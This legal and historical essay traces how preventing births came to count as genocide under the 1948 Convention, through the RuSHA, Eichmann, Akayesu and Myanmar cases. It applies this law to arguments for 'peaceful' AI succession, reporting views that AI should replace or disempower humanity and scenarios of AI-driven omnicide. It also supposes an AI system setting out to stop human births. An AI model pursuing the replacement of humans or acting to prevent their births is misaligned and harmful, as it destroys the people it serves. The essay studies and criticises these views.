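# Prevention of births as genocide in international law and what it implies for AI succession

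## The Genocide Convention and the idea of AI succession

Genocide is a crime under international law, defined by the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide (the Genocide Convention), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 9 December 1948. Under Article II, a person commits genocide by doing any of five listed acts with the aim of destroying a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. One of these acts is killing members of the group, and another is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". A government can therefore commit genocide without killing anyone, for example by sterilising every woman of a minority so that the minority dies out.

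Genocide is widely seen as the gravest crime. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda called it the "crime of crimes", but in 2001 the tribunal's appeal judges held that their statute ranks no crime above another and attributed the phrase to "general appreciation". The passage appears in *Hierarchy of crimes*, from the IRMCT, the UN body that inherited the tribunal's work.

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the main or only inheritors of civilisation. Some of its defenders consider it important that nobody is killed. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives, but that this does not justify force against people now alive or anyone's suicide. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a forum post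 about humans slowly losing influence to AI, defends a milder outcome in which AIs may pursue their own goals and become more powerful than humans "as long as this is done peacefully and lawfully".

The case for a peaceful AI succession relies heavily on everyone surviving, but that is no defence under the law of genocide.

### The text of Article II

The article opens with a clause that governs everything after it. An act counts only if someone commits it "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a group of one of the four kinds, and only if the target is the group "as such". The five acts are:

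- (a) killing members of the group;
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- (c) inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically;
- (d) imposing measures to prevent births within it;
- (e) forcibly moving its children to another group.

Only act (a) requires a death. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Genocide* describes the others as acts that may not kill anyone immediately but will eventually make the group disappear. Act (d) is the clearest case of biological destruction, which means ending a group by stopping it from reproducing. The University of Nottingham's *Imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group* reproduces the same wording from the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, and from United States criminal law. The United Nations fact sheet *The Convention on the Prevention and Punishment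 of the Crime of Genocide* (2023) notes that genocide can also take place in peacetime.

An act on the Convention's list is genocide only if the perpetrator aims to destroy the group, an aim lawyers call special intent. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide (Article 2)*, a digest of case law, quotes the Rwanda tribunal's 2001 Bagilishema judgment, which divides the crime into the prohibited act and the special intent. The prosecution must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. A militia that massacres villagers for their land, without caring who they are, has committed a prohibited act but lacks the special intent. For birth prevention to be genocide, whoever imposes the measures must intend both to prevent births and to destroy the group by doing so. An ordinary family-planning campaign has only the first of these purposes.

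According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the international tribunals have required an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group, but not necessarily all of it. They have judged whether a part is substantial sometimes by the number of victims relative to the group's size, and sometimes by who the victims were, as when the killers target all the men or the leading figures. On this reading, "in whole or in part" describes what the offender intended, so an offender can be guilty even if the group survives. The words "as such" add that the offender must target people because they belong to the group.

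The Convention protects four kinds of group but defines none of them, so judges have had to. In 1999 the Rwanda tribunal defined a racial group by hereditary physical traits, often linked to geography, and a religious group by shared beliefs or a shared way of worship. It defined an ethnic group by a common language and culture, or by how its members or other people see it. Those other people can include the perpetrators, so the Convention can protect a group partly because its persecutors believe it exists.

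The Convention's list of protected groups does not include political groups, and Cambodia shows how much that can exclude. The Khmer Rouge regime killed about a quarter of the population between 1975 and 1979, including members of the Khmer majority, the regime leaders' own group. Some people proposed the word "auto-genocide" for this. The judges of the special court for Cambodia did not adopt the term and confined the genocide charges to crimes against two minorities, the Cham Muslims and the Vietnamese. A catastrophe that affects a whole population is therefore not genocide just because of its size.

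### Who can answer for genocide

Article IV of the Convention makes rulers, public officials and private persons criminally liable for genocide, and high office brings no immunity. The Convention also makes conspiracy, attempt, complicity, and direct and public incitement punishable. It provides for trials either in the country where the crime took place or before an international criminal court, which did not come into being until half a century later. That court can try genocide only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that has ratified the Rome Statute, the accused is a national of such a state, or the UN Security Council refers the situation to it.

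Courts in other countries can sometimes hear such cases under universal jurisdiction, the power to try grave crimes that foreigners committed abroad. In November 2021 a court in Frankfurt convicted a member of the armed group Islamic State, also known as Daesh, of genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts this as the first genocide conviction of a member of a non-state armed group. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed the conviction in January 2023, and its judges singled out the organised enslavement of women and girls as the means used to destroy the minority. The case shows that a person can commit genocide without working for a government, and by means other than mass killing.

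The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague, settles disputes between states and cannot prosecute individuals, as *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* explains. That document comes from the IIMM, the UN's investigative body for Myanmar. The text of Article II does not make it obvious that a state, as opposed to its leaders, can commit genocide. The court settled this in 2007, in a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought over the wars in the former Yugoslavia. According to *The Bosnia Genocide Case* (2008), the court held that the Convention makes states responsible in addition to the individuals who face trial.

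A state can also violate the Convention by failing to try to prevent genocide. Article I obliges states to act when they know of a serious risk. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Serbia had violated this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide itself. The court first found that a state had committed genocide on 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya during the military's "clearance operations" of 2017. The ICJ treats the Convention's principles as customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the Convention.

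Much that falls short of genocide is still a crime against humanity. This is a listed grave act, such as enforced sterilisation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the lawyer James Stewart used the example of extermination to explain to Canadian parliamentarians that such crimes require no intent to destroy a group. He also said that the distinction is fine for lawyers and professors but hard for the public to follow, since other crimes can be equally horrific for their victims.

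### AI succession, violent and peaceful

The idea that machines will inherit the world is older than today's AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*). He was mostly making a prediction, whereas successionists today think such an outcome would be good or at least acceptable. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a gathering devoted to the idea, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Successionists there thought humans should hand the world over to AI even if humanity goes extinct as a result.

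*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay by an opponent, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name and separates two views that are often held together. "Control" successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. "Experiential" successionism is the view that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life, could be good, or even better than a human one. Handing over control need not stop anyone from having children, so the comparison with genocide applies more to Shiller's paper, which is about a world without humans, than to Barnett's comment, which is about control.

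Such a world could come about by violence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes scenarios in which someone uses AI to kill every human being. One motive it lists is the wish for a "fresh start" in which AI, free of humanity's flaws, replaces humans. Hardly any successionists defend such killing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to a future digital species replacing humanity.

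In the peaceful form, people die of old age and no new people take their place. Shiller mentions two ways this could happen. One is generational replacement, in which a generation raises artificial successors instead of children. Humanity would then be gone about 120 years after the last birth, going by the longest human lifespans on record. The other is a "gradual petering out", in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. This could take more than 900 years. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the previous one, and a generation of two billion would need about 31 halvings, at thirty years each, to shrink to a single person. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial progeny for company.

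Calling an extinction "peaceful" can also leave open whether it is voluntary or imposed. Births might end because everybody freely chose to have no children, or because somebody put a contraceptive in the water supply, and nobody would die early in either case. Shiller defends only the voluntary version and does not claim that anyone should be barred from having natural children, which leaves it unclear how the extinction would be completed if some people kept having them. A successionist who promises only that nobody will be killed has not said which version they mean, and Article II(d) concerns imposed measures.

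Barnett's condition that the change be lawful as well as peaceful seems to answer this. But Ian Turner, replying in the same thread, asked what those words could mean once humans had lost all influence, including over courts and the use of force. Barnett replied that each of us is already weak compared with the rest of society combined, yet the law still protects us. Turner was unconvinced, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. Turner's objection seems strong. A person today can rely on the law because other people, who are just as vulnerable, have reasons to maintain it, and it is not obvious that powerful AIs would share those reasons.

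AI could also replace humans without anyone deciding that it should. *Eigenism* (2026), which criticizes replacement, points out that it "need not come as open violence" and could happen as economic forces wear away human influence and people stand by.

### AI-driven depopulation

AI-driven depopulation is a fall in the human population through fewer births, caused by what AI systems do or by how people use them. It can happen without AI succession, for example if people with AI companions have fewer children and nobody intends AI to inherit anything. The term covers both deliberate and accidental causes, so using it doesn't imply that anyone is guilty.

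Birth rates were falling in much of the world long before AI could have affected them. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) takes the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, measures how it changed between 2020 and 2025, and projects that change forward to human extinction in 2394. AI plays no part in the calculation. The date is a weak forecast because it rests on extending one five-year trend over almost four centuries, but the calculation shows that a species can die out without any killing or plan. A falling population in an age of AI would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

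It is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower births. Adserà's *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025), a debate essay in a demographic journal, describes four channels: jobs and pay, reproductive medicine, dating platforms, and the influence of algorithms on people's ideas about parenthood. Several of these could either raise or lower fertility. Insecure work tends to lower it, and AI may make some work less secure. But AI may also make fertility treatment more successful and take over chores. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain who expected, on average, that 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks could be automated within a decade, but only 28% for caregiving. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* is more pessimistic. It quotes the sociologist Alice Evans on a "double squeeze" on romance, from economic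 disruption and from AI companions that offer affection on demand, but presents this as speculation.

None of these channels involves anyone who wants humanity to end. The law of genocide would bear on the idea of peaceful succession if an AI system set out to stop human births, or if a group of people used one to do so. The moral question is whether ending a people without killing anyone wrongs the members who are alive while births are being prevented. The legal question is whether the law would apply to an AI that did this to everyone, given that the Convention protects only four kinds of group and was written for human offenders and states.

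## How the prevention of births came to be counted as genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, coined the word "genocide" during the Second World War. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) formed it from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin *cide* (killing), but did not confine it to killing. He meant a coordinated plan to annihilate a national group by destroying the foundations of its life. He sorted Germany's methods in occupied Europe into eight fields: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. He placed mass killing in the physical field, along with starvation rations and the withholding of fuel and medicine. He placed measures to reduce births in the biological field, as part of what he called a "policy of depopulation".

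These biological measures were mostly administrative. In the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed, Poles could not marry each other without special permission from the governor, who refused it on principle. The occupiers separated men from women by deporting them for forced labour, and fed parents so poorly that fewer children were born and those children were less likely to survive. They paid subsidies to German families in Poland with three or more children, and to Dutch and Norwegian women who had children with German soldiers, because they regarded those two peoples as related to Germans by blood. Lemkin did not mention sterilisation in this passage. *A Theoretical Exercise*, a Stanford Law School memorandum (Austin, Atkins and colleagues, 2021), reports that by 1946 he was urging the Nuremberg judges to count forced sterilisation, forced abortion and the abduction of children as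 genocide.

Lemkin thought Germany was trying to leave its neighbours with fewer and weaker people, so that it would dominate them after the war even if its army lost. Lemkin's notes, reproduced on the history website PHDN, cite Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi politician. Rauschning reported that Hitler had spoken of "comparatively painless, or at any rate bloodless" ways to make unwanted races die out, such as keeping men and women apart for years. Historians dispute Rauschning's reliability, so the passage is better evidence of what Lemkin believed than of what Hitler planned.

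Lemkin gave two reasons why the destruction of a nation matters. The first is that the world has only as much culture and intellectual vigour as its nations create, so whoever destroys a nation deprives everyone else of its "future contributions to the world". This reason would apply just as well to a nation that died out by accident. The second concerns a wrong that somebody does to the nation itself, since Lemkin compared destroying a nation to killing a person and called both murder.

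### The resolution of 1946 and the first draft

The judges at the main Nuremberg trial did not use the word genocide in their 1946 judgment, and they punished only those crimes against humanity committed after the war began. Schabas writes in his introductory note for the UN, *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, that this limit prompted Cuba, India and Panama to take the matter to the General Assembly. On 11 December 1946 the Assembly adopted resolution 96(I), which defined genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" and compared it to homicide, the denial of an individual's right to live. Like Lemkin, the Assembly also mentioned the cultural and other contributions that humanity loses along with such groups. New Zealand's delegation quoted the resolution's definition in its report on the negotiations, also titled *Convention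 on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*.

The Assembly's comparison of genocide with homicide treats the group as ordinary criminal law treats a person. But a group, unlike a person, can be ended without causing any deaths, because it dies out if its members are prevented from having children. The Assembly did not draw this conclusion or list any methods of genocide, but its definition was broad enough to include the prevention of births.

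The UN Secretariat finished a first draft of the convention in June 1947, with help from Lemkin, the Romanian jurist Vespasian Pella, and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, the former French judge at Nuremberg. The draft divided genocide into three kinds. Physical genocide meant killing people or putting them in conditions that would kill them. Cultural genocide meant destroying what makes a group distinctive, such as its language, books and monuments. Biological genocide meant extinguishing a group by restricting its births. *Issues Draft of Genocide Resolution to Prevent Murder of Racial Religious Groups*, a report from the time by the news agency JTA, described this third kind as killing a group "through delayed action".

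The experts listed three ways to restrict births: sterilisation or compulsory abortion, segregation of the sexes, and obstacles to marriage. According to Austin and colleagues, the commentary on the draft gave the example of an authority that systematically assigns men and women to work in different places. An authority can restrict births this way without physically interfering with anyone.

Several governments commented on this part of the draft, and none of the comments that Austin and colleagues report opposed it. The United States wanted to add the word "compulsory" to the reference to restricting births. Siam asked for an explicit mention of racial bans on marriage. Norway remarked that only a state could commit genocide by obstructing marriage, and concluded that an international court should be able to try officials.

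### The trial of the Nazi race offices

While governments were considering the draft, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried fourteen officials who had carried out Nazi racial policy in occupied Europe. The trial is usually called the RuSHA case, after one of the defendants' organisations, the SS Race and Settlement Main Office. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Ulrich Greifelt and Others* (1949), the prosecutors charged them with crimes against humanity and war crimes, allegedly committed as part of a "systematic program of genocide". Genocide was not a separate offence under the law the tribunal applied. A defence lawyer, whose opening statement the Mazal Library reproduces, objected that international law did not generally recognise Lemkin's concept.

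Much of the evidence concerned births. In March 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered SS and police doctors to abort pregnancies that SS men or policemen had caused in the occupied East, unless the woman was "of good stock". Russian doctors were to be told the reason was social distress, so that nobody would suspect a general order. The order later also covered women doing slave labour in Germany. RuSHA's examiners assessed the race of the parents and refused an abortion if they expected a "racially valuable" child, whom the authorities would then bring up as German. The indictment, *The United States of America against Ulrich Greifelt* (Office of Military Government for Germany [US], 1947), alleged that the abortions were meant to keep the women available for work and, in the long run, to reduce the populations of the Eastern nations.

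The marriage rules partly failed. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of the Trials of War Criminals* (1949) describe how Himmler raised the minimum age of marriage to 28 for men and 25 for women. Poles then had fewer children within marriage but more outside it. Officials then discussed making illegitimate children more expensive, for example by demanding payment from every man who might be the father. They went further for foreign farm workers in Germany, planning to sterilise those they classed as inferior, distribute contraceptives inconspicuously, and permanently take away newborns within four weeks.

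Such a programme could easily turn into killing, as the treatment of the infants shows. The authorities gave those they considered valuable a German upbringing and sent others to separate homes. An official who visited one home reported to Himmler that each baby was getting half a litre of milk and one and a half cubes of sugar a day, and would die within months.

In its judgment of 10 March 1948, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that the organisations had shared the "twofold objective of weakening and eventually destroying other nations" and strengthening Germany at their expense. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*, the judges convicted eight defendants on all counts, convicted five only of membership in a criminal organisation, and acquitted one. The tribunal held Ulrich Greifelt, the chief defendant, responsible for kidnapping foreign children and for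 "hampering the reproduction of enemy nationals", but considered the evidence on abortions insufficient in his case.

The prosecutors largely failed to win convictions for abortion. They had charged ten defendants and argued that even voluntary abortion was a crime against the unborn child, because Germany had withdrawn the protection of the law from such children. According to *Nuremberg and the Crime of Abortion*, a law article, the tribunal convicted only two defendants, both of forcible abortion, acquitted one of that charge, and found the other seven not guilty of abortion.

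A Polish court heard similar evidence when it tried Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz. Höss said that Himmler had ordered the camp's experiments in mass castration and sterilisation. The law report of the trial, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, describes the aim as the biological destruction of the Slav nations under the "outside appearance of natural extinction".

### How the clause on births entered the Convention

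Less than a month after the RuSHA judgment, an Ad Hoc Committee of seven countries began to rewrite the Secretariat's draft. Its members were China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela. They first considered defining genocide simply as the intentional destruction of a group, in whole or in part. France and Venezuela objected that a strict reader might then exclude biological genocide whenever some of the group survived, and the committee rejected the definition.

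The committee then turned to a list of acts, which at first had no item on births. France's delegate thought that an item on conditions of life would cover measures against births, and worried that judges would read the text narrowly if it named particular methods. Poland's delegate said that "it was possible to destroy a group without destroying its members", for instance by keeping the sexes apart for a long time. Lebanon's delegate pointed out that nothing on the list condemned measures against births and proposed a separate item, and the committee agreed.

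The Polish remark, which Austin and colleagues quote from the minutes, is the clearest reason anyone gave for the clause. It distinguishes the fate of the group from that of its members.

The committee first adopted the phrase "any act or measure calculated to prevent births within the group" and later replaced it with one beginning "imposing measures". It explained in its commentary that the clause covered measures of any kind "intended forcibly to prevent the births" through which a group reproduces, including barriers to marriage. The word "forcibly", which does not appear in the clause itself, suggests that the members had compulsion in mind, not couples who choose to remain childless. They left later courts, including the one that tried Adolf Eichmann, to work out what "imposing" requires.

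The draft then went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, which met in Paris in the autumn of 1948. Only the Soviet Union proposed changing the clause on births. It wanted to name the means, "sterilization and enforced abortion", in a list of examples. According to the United Nations minutes of 22 October, the Soviet delegate Platon Morozov explained that these lists contained the acts the Nazis had committed most often. He wanted the list to stay open because nobody could foresee what forms of genocide criminals might invent. The committee had already decided against an open list.

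The minutes of the next day, the United Nations' *Eighty-second meeting* (1948), show little disagreement about births. Morozov accepted that preventing births could be genocide and objected only to the wording. Iran's delegate answered that the general wording already covered sterilisation and compulsory abortion. The committee rejected the Soviet text by 30 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions, and adopted the existing clause by 30 votes to none, with 3 abstentions. The committee had 58 members, so many of them did not take part in the vote.

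The committee's general wording covered bans on marriage and the separation of men from women, the main measures that Lemkin had described in 1944. A closed list naming only sterilisation and abortion would have excluded them. Lemkin later wrote that the delegates remembered sterilisation and castration, but that not all of them knew how often past persecutors had restricted marriage.

### Why the transfer of children stayed in and culture did not

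The Secretariat's experts had classed the forced transfer of children to another group as cultural genocide. The Ad Hoc Committee left it out of its list of acts against a group's physical existence, and on 23 October Greece proposed adding it. The Greek delegate, Vallindas, argued that abduction could destroy a group as effectively as the prevention of births and that there was "no difference between sterilization, abortion and abduction". He also said that abducted children could face conditions that would seriously harm or kill them. He wanted to keep the subject separate from the Greek civil war, in which Greece accused the communists of taking tens of thousands of children abroad, but other delegates noticed the connection. The Polish delegate complained that Vallindas had given the matter a political slant.

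The American delegate, Maktos, asked what difference it made to the destruction of a group whether someone prevented a birth half an hour before it happened or took the child half an hour after. He added that the two would look much alike "in the eyes of a mother". Uruguay's delegate argued that because the committee had condemned preventing births, it should also condemn abducting infants, converting them to another religion and raising them as enemies of their own people. Both delegates took the clause on births as settled and used it to justify the clause on children.

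The two acts Maktos compares are alike only in their effect on the group, and perhaps on the parents. An abducted child is alive, can suffer from the abduction, and may one day return, whereas preventing a conception leaves no child who could suffer or return.

Belgium feared that the proposal would make the Convention too broad, since moving people does not necessarily destroy them. The Dutch delegate wondered whether forcing children to attend a school that taught in another language would count. Morozov said there were historical records of children being killed, but none of a forced transfer that amounted to genocide. This objection was weak because the RuSHA judgment, seven months earlier, had dealt with the kidnapping of children, although the judges convicted the kidnappers of crimes against humanity rather than genocide. The committee accepted the Greek proposal after discussing it.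 According to Austin and colleagues, that discussion limited the proposal to transfers intended to destroy the group physically.

Judging by the minutes, the committee adopted the children's clause before it excluded cultural genocide, although Schabas describes the clause as an exception agreed afterwards. On 23 October several delegates wanted to postpone the Greek proposal because the committee had not yet decided about cultural genocide. Austin and colleagues place the proposal's adoption at that meeting and the decision on cultural genocide at the next, the United Nations' *Eighty third meeting* (1948), on 25 October. The committee therefore accepted the transfer of children as a way to destroy a group physically, as Greece and the United States had urged, and not as an exception to a decision it had already made.

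Opponents of the cultural genocide category mainly argued that most of the acts it covered were not serious enough. The United States argued that the new crime was extremely serious and that, of all the acts on the cultural list, only the transfer of children was barbarous enough to be included. France opposed the category in principle. Even Vallindas thought that other rules, especially those protecting minorities, could deal with banned languages and burned books. These delegates could all hold their positions while accepting that such acts can destroy a people's identity.

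Delegates also refused to include forced displacement. Syria proposed to count forcing people from their homes by threatening them with ill-treatment, and its delegate argued that the committee was discussing offences against human dignity. Cuba's delegate replied that genocide was essentially the destruction of a human group. The committee rejected the proposal by 29 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 9 December, all 56 countries taking part in the General Assembly vote supported adopting the Convention.

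### What the drafters were protecting

The drafters' definition of genocide included killing a group's members and preventing its births, but not attacking its language or expelling it from its territory. These decisions fit best with the view that the drafters wanted to protect a group's continued existence as a population.

Culture still has a place in the Convention, because the clause on transferring children is hard to explain without it. Children who grow up in another group may live long lives and have many descendants, but their original group loses them because they no longer belong to it, and belonging depends partly on language, religion and upbringing. Uruguay's delegate made this point when he spoke of forced conversion. Judge Riad of Egypt, whom Lemkin quoted with approval, went further and held that a group can be destroyed when another cultural identity replaces its own. But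 most supporters of the Greek proposal argued that the group would lose a generation, which would also be true of a group with no distinctive culture.

The delegates said much less about the living members of the group. The plainest reference to what a living person would lose is Maktos's remark about a mother, which concerned abortion and abduction rather than the clause on births as a whole. In the debates that Austin and colleagues trace, nobody named as victims the children who would never be born, although the RuSHA prosecutors had named the unborn as victims. The committee did not need to decide whom the prevention of births morally wrongs.

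Some reasons that readers now associate with the clause came from outside the debates on it. The fear of a deliberate shift in the balance of populations came from Lemkin. In his later autobiography, he also explained that a group's historical existence is "achieved through reproduction within the group", a fuller defence of the clause than any delegate offered in October 1948. Moses, in *The Holocaust Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, argues that Lemkin made his concept broad for political reasons, to cover both Jewish and non-Jewish victims of Nazi occupation, and that the Convention narrowed it. Even if that is right, the Convention kept the clause on births, and no delegate voted against it.

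Austin and colleagues, writing about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, conclude from the drafting that the prevention of births can be genocide even without mass killing. No delegate put the question to a vote in that form, but the conclusion is well supported. The United States asked for wording under which "any" of the listed acts would be enough, the Ad Hoc Committee voted for a separate item on births, and Poland's delegate said outright that a group can perish while its members live. The delegates did not develop a theory of why a group's survival matters so much. They took that from resolution 96(I) and argued only about which acts could bring a group to an end.

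## What counts as imposing measures to prevent births

The delegates who adopted the clause on births in 1948 did not define its terms, and for decades few courts had occasion to define them. According to *Genocide by Preventing Births* (Radhakrishnan and Grey, 2026), the judgment against Myanmar was the first in which an international court found that this form of genocide had taken place. Until then, lawyers interpreting the clause had to rely mainly on one trial in Jerusalem, a few paragraphs by judges of the Rwanda tribunal, and legal commentaries.

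The International Criminal Court (ICC) works from a list of elements that its member states adopted in 2002. To convict someone of genocide by preventing births, its judges must find that:

1. the accused imposed certain measures on one or more people;
2. those people belonged to a national, ethnical, racial or religious group;
3. the accused intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part, as such;
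4. the purpose of the measures was to prevent births within the group;
5. the conduct was part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group, or could by itself have destroyed the group.

The Convention has no counterpart to the last item, so that item matters only at the ICC. The first item requires only one victim, so a doctor who sterilises a single woman can commit the act if the operation is part of a wider campaign.

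### When a measure is imposed

Adolf Eichmann, the SS official who organised the deportation of Europe's Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961 under an Israeli law modelled partly on the Convention. The fourth count accused him of devising measures to prevent births among Jews. In paragraph 199 of the judgment, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the District Court held that imposing measures means "actually putting the measures into effect, at least to the point of giving orders". The prosecutors had not proved that Eichmann had taken any sterilisation measures that far.

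The judges considered it fully proved that Eichmann was responsible for the order to perform abortions in Theresienstadt, a ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia, and for its being carried out. The ghetto's former commander, Karl Rahm, had said at his own trial that a Jewish official there reminded him of a duty to carry out abortions. A visiting SS officer then told Rahm that Eichmann had directly notified the head of the ghetto's Jewish administration of this duty. In paragraph 244, the judges convicted Eichmann of forbidding births in the ghetto and ordering the termination of pregnancies in 1943 and 1944, "with intent to exterminate the Jewish people".

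These two outcomes mean that a person imposes a measure by ordering it, even if other people carry it out. Someone who drafts a plan for mass sterilisation but never acts on it has not imposed a measure, though if others agreed to the plan, they may all be guilty of conspiracy. The court's wording suggests that an order would count even if everyone ignored it, but the judges did not have to decide that, because people at Theresienstadt obeyed.

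The word "imposing" also implies coercion. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took this view in its 1996 commentary on a draft code of international crimes, concluding that a state's voluntary birth-control programme falls outside the clause. The drafting committee's 1948 remark about preventing births "forcibly" supports this reading.

Coercion need not involve physical force. The Rwanda tribunal held in 1998 that members of a group can be led not to have children "through threats or trauma". For another genocidal act, forcibly transferring children, the ICC's member states agreed that force includes fear of violence, detention, psychological oppression, abuse of power and taking advantage of a coercive environment. It would be odd to read "imposing" in the birth-prevention clause more narrowly than "forcibly" in the child-transfer clause.

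Deception is harder to classify, because a deceived person does not feel forced. Suppose nurses give the women of a minority a long-acting contraceptive and tell them it is a vaccine. None of the leading judgments on the clause covers such a case, but the nurses have probably imposed a measure, since the women have no more say than if someone had held them down. The ICC's rules on enforced sterilisation, a separate crime, support this answer, because under those rules consent obtained through deception is not genuine.

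Cash incentives are the most difficult case. If a government pays women of a poor minority to undergo sterilisation, and a woman who refuses loses nothing, the government has made an offer and has not imposed a measure. This seems to hold even if the officials secretly hope the minority will disappear, because they would then have the special intent but would not have committed the prohibited act. If they cut the food rations of women who refuse, they are making a threat, and the clause would apply.

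Many real programmes would fall between these two. A payment worth several years' income is still an offer, but it is hard to call the choice free if the government made the family destitute before offering the money. The ICC's phrase about taking advantage of a coercive environment would fit that situation well, but would fit less well if the poverty had other causes. A sensible test would be whether refusing leaves people worse off than they have a right to be, but the leading judgments contain no such test.

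The clause does not cover contraception that people freely choose, however far the birth rate falls. A woman has not freely chosen an irreversible operation if the clinic told her it was reversible.

### Physical, legal and mental measures

The most influential definition of "measures" comes from the trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor who in 1998 became the first person convicted of genocide by an international court. The judgment lists sexual mutilation, sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage (paragraph 507). It adds that measures can be mental as well as physical (paragraph 508). Rape, for example, can be such a measure if the victim afterwards refuses to have children.

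The tribunal repeated the list a year later, with slightly different wording, in paragraph 53 of its judgment against Georges Rutaganda, a militia leader. The text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network has "enforced sterilization" and "forced separation" where the Akayesu judgment had "the practice of sterilization" and "separation of the sexes". The added adjectives further support the view that the clause is about coercion.

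Sterilisation is the standard example because it directly removes a person's ability to have children. But a measure can count without being fully effective, so separating the sexes or forbidding marriage can qualify too. Nehemiah Robinson reached this conclusion in his 1960 commentary on the Convention, though he exaggerated in arguing that these measures were "equally restrictive" and had the same results. Separation works only while someone enforces it, and a marriage ban works only if people do not have children outside marriage, as many Poles did when Himmler raised the minimum marriage age.

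Many harmless institutions separate men from women, including prisons, monasteries and some armies. Separation would count as a measure to prevent births only if that were its purpose. Purpose would also decide whether a marriage rule counts, since every country forbids some marriages, such as those between siblings or with children.

Restrictions are often less absolute than the ones on the tribunal's list. In its case against Myanmar, The Gambia argued that the authorities had required Rohingya couples to obtain marriage permits and limit how many children they had, and had refused to register births (Vitug 2026, *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar*). A permit system may delay some marriages and prevent others. The jurist Pieter Drost thought that partial prevention is enough, and this must be right, since requiring total prevention would exclude almost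 every restriction that governments have used. Refusing to register births is a weaker example because the children already exist, although parents may decide against having a child who will never have papers.

*A Legal Analysis of Genocide by "Imposing Measures Intended to Prevent Births"* (2024) proposes a longer list, which includes forced miscarriage, forced religious conversion and "certain killings". If these include killings of infants, it is unclear how they prevent births, since the infants have already been born. But deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, reports that the court relied on the killing of infants as well as the official restrictions in its finding on births. Witnesses saw members of the security forces take babies from their mothers' laps and throw them into a river. Such killings make more sense as evidence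 that the perpetrators wanted the Rohingya to have no next generation than as measures that themselves prevented births.

Trauma that makes people unwilling to have children is hard to prove. In its case against Serbia, Bosnia argued that rape had left some women infertile, that sexual violence had prevented men from fathering children, and that husbands might reject women whom soldiers had raped. In 2007 the ICJ found too little evidence for any of these claims. In 2015, in a similar case brought by Croatia, it held that rape can fall under the clause on births, but only if it affects the victims' capacity to procreate.

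It is unclear whether "capacity" includes willingness. A woman who cannot bear to be touched after a rape may be physically able to have children, and the Akayesu judges would have counted her case as prevention of births. The Gambia argued for the broader view. It told the court that Rohingya survivors had suffered miscarriages and infertility, that many found it difficult to resume sexual relations, and that stigma made them less likely to marry. O'Brien (2026), in *Sexual and Gender-Based Violence in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, reports that the court recognised rape and reproductive violence as integral to the destruction of the Rohingya. That is more general than a finding that trauma alone can be a measure to prevent births.

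### The aim of preventing births

The aim of preventing births is separate from the special intent to destroy a group. An ordinary family-planning campaign has the aim without the intent. Soldiers who rape women during a campaign to destroy a group may want the group destroyed without giving any thought to future births. The rapes could still be genocide as serious bodily or mental harm, act (b) on the Convention's list, but not as prevention of births. Croatia's claim under the prevention-of-births clause failed because Croatia did not prove this aim.

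The perpetrator also does not have to expect the measures themselves to destroy the group. Schabas reads the clause on births as covering measures that are merely ancillary to a genocidal plan, unlike the clause on conditions of life, which applies only if someone has "calculated" those conditions to destroy the group physically. The Jerusalem court, for example, convicted Eichmann of preventing births at Theresienstadt, even though the Nazis were destroying the Jews mainly by killing them and the court did not regard the prevention of births as an explicit part of the "final solution".

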